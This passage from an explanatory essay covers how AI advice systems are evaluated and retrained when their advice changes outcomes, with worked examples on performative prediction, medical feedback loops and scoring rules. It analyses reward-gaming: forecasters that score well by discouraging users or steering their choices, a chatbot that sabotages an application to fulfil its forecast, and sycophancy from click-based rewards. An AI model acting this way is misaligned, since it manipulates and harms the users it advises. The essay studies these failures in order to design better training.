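The example assumes that a user who follows the first recommendation is no more likely than anyone else to follow the second. In practice, the same motivation may lead people to follow both. If half of users followed every recommendation and the other half followed none, average pay would be £45,000. Average uptake would still be 50%, but the advice would now do good. A developer therefore needs to know which steps each user follows, as well as the overall uptake.

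Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any uptake rate θ between 0 and 1, recommending the best decisions can do arbitrarily worse than leaving people to their habits. If the adviser instead chooses the best recommendations for the actual θ, people do at least as well as they would without advice, and higher uptake never makes them worse off.

They also simulate a machine whose operator's habit is never to repair it. Advice designed for an operator who always follows it reduces the return by up to 13.34% compared with the best advice for the actual θ. The loss disappears once θ reaches 0.88. If the operator's habit is instead to repair the machine once it breaks, the loss is at most about 4%.

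An adviser can ignore the fact that users follow only some of its advice if each decision has no effect on later situations, as when a doctor treats a series of unrelated patients. Following only some of the advice can even help when both the advice and the users' own habits are flawed, because a mixture of the two may be better than either alone.

### Advice given to many users at once

A recommendation can also be good for one user and bad when everyone receives it. Suppose 1,000 drivers normally take route A, which always takes 30 minutes. Route B takes 20 + n/50 minutes when n drivers use it. A navigation app advises some of the drivers to take route B, and everyone who gets the advice follows it.

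| Drivers advised to take B | Time on B (minutes) | Saving per advised driver | Average saving across all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.2 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| 250 | 25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 500 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 40 | −10 | −10 |

If the app advises only 10 drivers, each saves almost 10 minutes, but if it advises everyone, each loses 10 minutes. Advising 250 saves the most time overall.

If the company ran a trial that advised 10 randomly chosen drivers, it would correctly find that they saved 9.8 minutes each. But it would be badly wrong to expect the same saving if it advised everyone. If the trial advised a random half of the drivers, the company would find no benefit, because both routes would then take 30 minutes. Randomisation makes the groups comparable in each trial, but each result applies only when the app advises the same share of drivers.

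The advice can also affect people in the comparison group. Suppose 100 people are competing for 50 jobs, and a chatbot coaches a random half of them. If 30 of the coached applicants and 20 of the others get jobs, coaching appears to raise a person's chance by 20 percentage points. But without any coaching, each half would have got about 25 jobs, so coaching only moved about 5 jobs from the uncoached half to the coached half. Coaching everyone would not get more people hired, because there would still be only 50 jobs.

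Randomising whole groups can measure these effects. The app's developer could advise every driver in some randomly chosen towns and none in the others, then compare average journey times. If every town were like the example, journeys would take 40 minutes in the advised towns and 30 in the others, which would reveal the 10-minute loss. To find the best share of drivers to advise, she could randomly assign different shares to different towns, then randomly choose which drivers to advise in each town.

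This requires many towns, because a single accident or road closure can affect every driver in a town. It also assumes that advice in one town doesn't affect traffic in another. Users of a career chatbot are harder to divide into separate groups, since people in different towns may apply for the same jobs.

Group trials can also estimate the effects of people's actions. *Peer Encouragement Designs in Causal Inference with Partial Interference* (2016) extends the complier effect to groups whose members affect one another, and separates the effect of a person's own action from that of her peers' actions. The method assumes that encouraging one person doesn't change whether her peers act. The paper argues that this is plausible for personalised online content. It might also hold for private conversations with a chatbot, unless users pass the advice on to their friends.

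The results of a group trial also depend on how many people follow the advice. If only half of the drivers follow it, advising all 1,000 puts 500 on route B, and nobody loses time. If the developer then makes the app more persuasive and everyone follows the same advice, every journey takes 10 minutes longer.

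## Training an AI adviser on outcomes it has influenced

A biased grade does more harm when a developer uses it to train the adviser. Training changes the model to raise its score, whether or not the advice improves. Users then receive different advice, which changes their outcomes, and those outcomes become the data for the next round of training.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, described this cycle mathematically. Let θ stand for a model's settings, which determine its predictions. D(θ) is the distribution the model induces, meaning the mix of people and outcomes the developer will see once the model is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on one case z, for example by the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Retraining picks the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the present model produced:

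next model = the θ′ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The developer treats the data as fixed when she does this, although they may change as soon as she uses the new model.

The jobseekers' chance of getting a job was 40% after a forecast of 30%, and 50% after a forecast of 70%. If their chance rises linearly with the forecast, it equals 32.5% plus a quarter of the forecast. After a forecast of 70%, half of them get jobs, so the retrained model forecasts 50%. After that forecast, 45% get jobs, and further retraining gives forecasts of 45%, 43.75% and so on towards 43.3%, where the forecast matches the result.

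Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model:

- **Performatively stable:** the model is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining returns the same model.
- **Performatively optimal:** no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that its own use would produce.

The stable forecast of 43.3% has an average squared error of 0.2456. A forecast of 40% has a slightly lower error, 0.2450, even though 42.5% of the jobseekers then get jobs. The lower forecast discourages a few people, which makes the results a little easier to predict. The optimal model is therefore less accurate about people's chances than the stable one, and slightly fewer people get jobs under it.

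### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε × β / γ < 1

- **Sensitivity (ε)** is how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. For the jobseekers it is 0.25, because raising the forecast by 10 points raises the share who get jobs by 2.5.
- **Smoothness (β)** limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change slightly. A smaller β means a smoother loss.
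- **Strong convexity (γ)** is the minimum curvature of the loss. If the loss forms a steep-sided bowl when plotted against the model's settings, a small change in the data barely moves its lowest point.

For squared error in this example, β equals γ, so the ratio is 0.25. After each round of retraining, the distance to 43.3% is a quarter of what it was before. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

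Repeated retraining never reaches a stable forecast in the earlier example of a school that helps students whose predicted chance of graduating is below 60%. If the model forecasts 50%, the school helps them and 75% graduate. The retrained model then forecasts 75%, so the school stops helping and 50% graduate. The forecasts keep alternating, and every other year group goes without help.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, note that such jumps are common wherever people act on a threshold. Sometimes no single stable model exists, and sometimes one exists but no known algorithm reliably finds it quickly. They prove that a developer can avoid both problems by choosing at random among the models that training has produced so far. The training method only needs to have "no regret", meaning its average loss eventually gets as low as that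 of the best single model chosen in hindsight. The proof assumes nothing about how people respond to predictions.

The school could do this by retraining on all its past year groups instead of only the latest. After an initial forecast of 50%, its forecasts would be 75%, 62.5%, 58.3%, 62.5% and 60%, and would converge to 60%. A random choice among these models is stable in the long run, but like the random predictions described earlier, it would leave 60% of students without help.

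### A stable model can be the worst one

In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved that the only stable model can be the worst possible model, even when retraining reliably converges on it. Their example is abstract, but the same algebra could describe a chatbot that coaches jobseekers. Let θ, from 0 to 1, be the amount of coaching, and let z be the effort a user puts in. The coaching has a benefit of θ × z and a penalty of θ²/2. A user's effort is three quarters of the amount of coaching, so z = 0.75θ.

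| Round | Coaching | Net benefit expected from the old data | Actual net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | – | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

At full coaching, users put in an effort of 0.75. If the developer treats that effort as fixed, coaching of 0.75 looks best, so she cuts back to that level, and users then reduce their effort too. Each cut looks like an improvement when judged on the old data but makes results worse. The process converges to a stable point with no coaching and no effort. The convergence condition holds here because ε × β / γ is 0.75.

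Perdomo and colleagues proved an upper limit on the distance between stable and optimal models. This limit is small when predictions have little influence and the loss depends only weakly on the data. In the coaching example, the limit is 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it rules nothing out.

Miller and colleagues recommend learning how the data change under different models, then choosing the model that does best once people have responded to it. The coaching developer could try two amounts of coaching on randomly chosen users, find that effort rises with coaching, and choose the full amount. Retraining alone would not have shown her this, because it only finds the model that would have suited the last round's users.

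### When the model decides whose outcomes the developer sees

*When Predictions Shape Reality* describes a feedback loop in which a bank's future data include only the loans its model approved. A career chatbot that encourages only some users to apply would leave a similar gap in its developer's records.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this gap can ruin retraining even when predictions don't change anyone's behaviour. In terms of loans, its example has 90 applicants of type A and 10 of type B, all of whom would repay. The bank's model can either rate both types' chance of repaying at 50% or rate type B higher, but raising one rating lowers the other. Equal ratings would fit best if the bank saw everyone's results. But if the model starts out even slightly in favour of type B, the bank lends only to type B, and all ten repay.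 Retraining on those ten pushes the ratings as far apart as the model allows, perhaps to 99% for type B and 1% for type A.

Their remedy keeps rejected applicants in the training data and makes a pessimistic assumption about them. Let ℓ1 be the model's loss on an applicant if she would repay, and ℓ0 its loss if she would not. The bank doesn't know her probability of repaying, but it may know that it lies between l and u. For her, training uses

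worst-case loss = ℓ0 + log(e^(l(ℓ1 − ℓ0)) + e^(u(ℓ1 − ℓ0)))

which is never lower than her true expected loss. The limits come from similar applicants whom the bank accepted in earlier rounds. If 60% of them repaid, and the bank assumes that her probability differs from theirs by at most 10 points, then l is 50% and u is 70%.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove that if retraining on complete records would converge, their method stays within a limited distance of the stable model, although it may not converge itself. They tested it in a simulation based on real credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The model's predictions raised the later credit scores of people likely to repay and lowered the scores of people unlikely to repay. Their method nearly matched retraining on everyone's results, and the gap between the limits for rejected applicants narrowed to about 8 points.

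Two alternatives did worse. Reusing data from earlier rounds made almost no difference, because those rounds also left out rejected applicants. A doubly robust estimator performed very badly, possibly because a strict threshold leaves no overlap between accepted and rejected applicants.

The new method depends on an assumption about how quickly repayment rates can change between similar people, which a bank can't confirm from records of accepted applicants. Overstating the true rate of change by 50% increased the distance to the stable model from 0.21 to 0.28, but the loss stayed the same to three decimal places. Understating it by 50% reduced the distance to 0.16, although the proof may then no longer hold. A bank could estimate the rate of change by accepting a few applicants at random. The method is still designed to reach the stable model, which Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge may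 be a poor one.

### Medical models retrained on treated patients

Retraining can undo the benefit of a useful medical model. In the earlier example of patients with a 40% risk of deteriorating, treatment cuts the rate to 10%, so a model retrained on those outcomes predicts 10%. If doctors then stop treating such patients, the rate returns to 40%, and the next retrained model predicts 40% again.

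*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyses what happens when a hospital replaces a score that doctors already act on. Repeated refitting can make the score alternate between high and low, or it can settle on a score that accounts for its own effect. Suppose doctors treat patients more intensively when the score is higher, so that the risk after treatment is 40% minus three quarters of the score. With the original score of 40%, 10% of patients deteriorate. Repeated retraining settles on a score of 22.9%, which is perfectly accurate because 22.9% of patients then deteriorate, more than twice as many as with the original score.

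A model's wrong predictions can also come true when people act on them. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with the records of 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom died. The simulation assumed that when the model wrongly predicted a death and doctors trusted it, they switched to palliative care and the patient died. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 would otherwise die, a model that raises false alarms for 20% of the other 900 would cause 180 more deaths if doctors always trusted it. The next model would then learn from records showing 280 deaths.

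When doctors fully trusted the model, the share of survivors it wrongly predicted would die started at 20% and rose with each update. The AUC hardly changed, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order. Updating the model regularly worked better than never updating it when predictions had no effect on patients, but worse when they did. False alarms rose fastest when the model was updated on only the latest data, and considerably more slowly when doctors were more sceptical.

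*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes the end point as a model that predicts its own outputs. Hospitals often test a model in a silent trial, in which doctors don't see its predictions. Such a trial can't reveal this problem because the predictions can't influence what doctors do. In the simulations, simpler models and thresholds that produced fewer false alarms slowed the decline. Having people correct a random half of the model's errors also worked better than halving the errors by changing the threshold.

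Both papers assume that a trusted false alarm always ends in death, which is far harsher than what happens in real care. They show how the loop could work, but not how much harm it does in hospitals.

The 2022 paper summarises earlier work on similar loops in recommender systems, which showed that recommendations can make popular items more popular, reduce the variety people see and make users more alike. It also cites a proof that if a city sends patrols only where they discover crime, it eventually sends all of them to the area that had slightly more crime at the start. Similarly, if a career chatbot recommends whichever of two equally good courses has more recorded successes, a lucky start for one could mean that it never recommends the other again.

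### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Retraining treats the last round's outcomes as fixed. A developer could instead reward the adviser for how accurate its forecasts are after they have affected the outcome. This reward can favour forecasts that make people's lives more predictable.

Suppose a chatbot tells a team its chance of finishing a project on time. The team gives up if the forecast is 10%, which leaves it with a 10% chance, and persists if the forecast is 60%, which gives it a 60% chance. Both forecasts are accurate, but an accurate forecast p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the discouraging forecast and 0.24 for the encouraging one. A reward for low squared error therefore favours telling the team that it will probably fail.

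Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters who can't affect the outcome get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If the team had a 60% chance regardless of the forecast, a forecast of 10% would have an expected error of 0.49, compared with 0.24 for a forecast of 60%. The guarantee fails once the forecast changes the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which only one forecast would be accurate but a different one scores better.

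One of their examples is a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and under the assumed response, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. A forecast of 100% is slightly inaccurate, since a run then ruins the bank 94.6% of the time. Yet it scores best, with an expected squared error of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the accurate forecast of 10%.

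When there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a developer can design a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as accurate as she likes. But the rule must penalize the same mistake far more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might predict badly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 cases with five outcomes and found that errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

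The developer could add a bonus for success, since Perdomo suggests that a forecaster's score should reward good outcomes. Suppose the chatbot's reward is a bonus b if the team succeeds, minus the squared error of its forecast. The encouraging forecast then has a higher expected reward than the discouraging one if b is more than 0.3. But if a forecast of 90% would raise the team's chance to 65%, that exaggerated forecast has the highest expected reward once b is more than 1. To set the bonus, the developer has to know how people respond to forecasts.

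Oesterheld and colleagues also discuss training methods that, like retraining, hold the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast. Under suitable conditions, these methods lead to accurate forecasts without rewarding the chatbot for choosing forecasts that make the outcome predictable. The final forecast depends on where training starts. If the team gives up after any forecast below 35%, a model that begins at 30% ends at 10%, and one that begins at 40% ends at 60%.

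A developer who uses such methods could still reward influence by accident. Hudson (2025) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that this can happen when developers select among models, or when a model learns to search for the forecast with the best expected score. If a company tests ten advisers on real teams and keeps the one with the lowest error, it will tend to keep one that discourages people.

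### Competing forecasters

A separate forecast for each action avoids some of these problems, but it also lets a forecaster influence the choice of action. Suppose a user has a 50% chance of promotion in one job and 25% in another, and takes whichever job the chatbot rates higher. The chatbot's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better. If the chatbot reports both chances correctly, she takes the better job and its expected score is −0.69. If it says the better job offers only a 20% chance, its expected score is −0.56, because she takes the other job and never discovers the error.

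Hudson proposes using two or more forecasters and giving each its own score minus the average score of the others. If both forecasters are accurate, neither gains by steering the user towards a more predictable job, because this raises both scores equally. The user also judges each job by its most favourable forecast. If one forecaster gives the better job a 20% chance and the other correctly gives it 50%, she takes that job, and their expected scores are −0.92 and −0.69 respectively. After subtraction, the inaccurate forecaster's expected score is −0.23.

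Hudson proves that with this arrangement, the user takes the best action in every equilibrium, meaning whenever no forecaster could gain by changing only its own forecasts. The forecasts for that action are also honest. Forecasts for the actions she doesn't take may still be wrong, unless she sometimes chooses at random among several actions.

In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, ordinary training made forecasts more accurate for the chosen action but eventually less accurate across all actions, and the simulated user's results stopped improving early. With competitive training, both accuracy and the user's results kept improving. Competitive training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson calls this a toy environment, and real users would be much harder to model.

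The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If a rival has no information and always forecasts 50%, its score is −0.69 whatever happens, so subtracting that score no longer cancels the gain from steering. Suppose the user averages the two forecasts for each job. The informed forecaster can say 20% for the better job and 25% for the other, which makes the averages 35% and 37.5%. The user then takes the worse job, and the informed forecaster beats its rival by 0.13. The two would have tied if the informed forecaster had been honest.

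The proof also assumes that forecasts affect the outcome only through the choice of action, which is doubtful when encouragement affects an interview. Suppose a candidate who applies has a 50% chance of success if a chatbot tells her 50%. If a second chatbot tells her 60% instead, her extra confidence raises her chance to 56%. The second chatbot scores better, with an expected squared error of 0.248 compared with 0.250 for the first, because its forecast moved her chance closer to the number it gave.

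A forecaster may have other ways to influence the world. A chatbot that predicts an application will fail and then helps write it could score well by writing it badly. Competition doesn't protect against this, so the developer would need to separate the system that makes forecasts from the one that helps the user.

### Rewarding good outcomes that users report

Most users want good results more than accurate forecasts, so a developer might reward advice when people follow it and say it worked. This reward could favour advice that is safe, agreeable or easy to confirm. The invented figures below compare three recommendations, each given to 1,000 jobseekers.

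| Recommendation | Users who follow it | Followers who say it worked | Extra people in better jobs because of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply to other firms | 400 | 65% | 60 |
| Do what you were already planning | 800 | 75% | 0 |
| Update your CV | 900 | 95% | 0 |

The only recommendation that helps anyone get a better job has the lowest success rate. It looks even worse by total successes, with 260 compared with 600 and 855 for the other two. Missing reports from users won't correct this ranking. If users are four times as likely to report a success as a failure, the success rates among reports become 88%, 92% and 99%.

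An adviser can also raise its success rate by choosing whom to encourage. In the earlier example of useless advice given to 1,000 users, the success rate would be 54% if everyone followed it. If the chatbot encouraged only the motivated users, the rate would be 70%, although nobody would be better off.

The developer could instead base the reward on the difference in outcomes between users randomly chosen to receive a recommendation and users who don't receive it. For the three recommendations in the table, this difference is 6, 0 and 0 percentage points, so the useful one gets the highest reward. But measuring the difference takes many users. If half of the jobseekers would get better jobs without advice, the developer would need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference. A developer could do this for a few common recommendations, but not for each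 of the millions of answers a chatbot gives.

### Language models trained on feedback

Evidence from language models supports part of this argument. Click-based rewards probably contributed to OpenAI's sycophantic update. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, far fewer users regretted their decisions when the chatbot had been trained on hindsight ratings. A later result, even one simulated by a language model, can therefore be a better training signal than immediate approval.

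Simulated hindsight also provides a result for every conversation, so the developer doesn't have to wait months or depend on the few users who report back. But shopping was an easy case, because the chatbot couldn't change the products. A simulator for career advice would have to predict whether the user would follow it, whether encouragement would help her at an interview, and what would happen if thousands of others received the same advice.

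If the developer built that simulator from ordinary usage records, it could reproduce the biases in those records. A simulator built from the records of the 1,000 users without correcting for bias would predict a 23-point benefit from useless advice, and training would make the chatbot more persuasive when giving that advice. Data from randomised trials could correct the simulator, at least for the kinds of advice and users in those trials.
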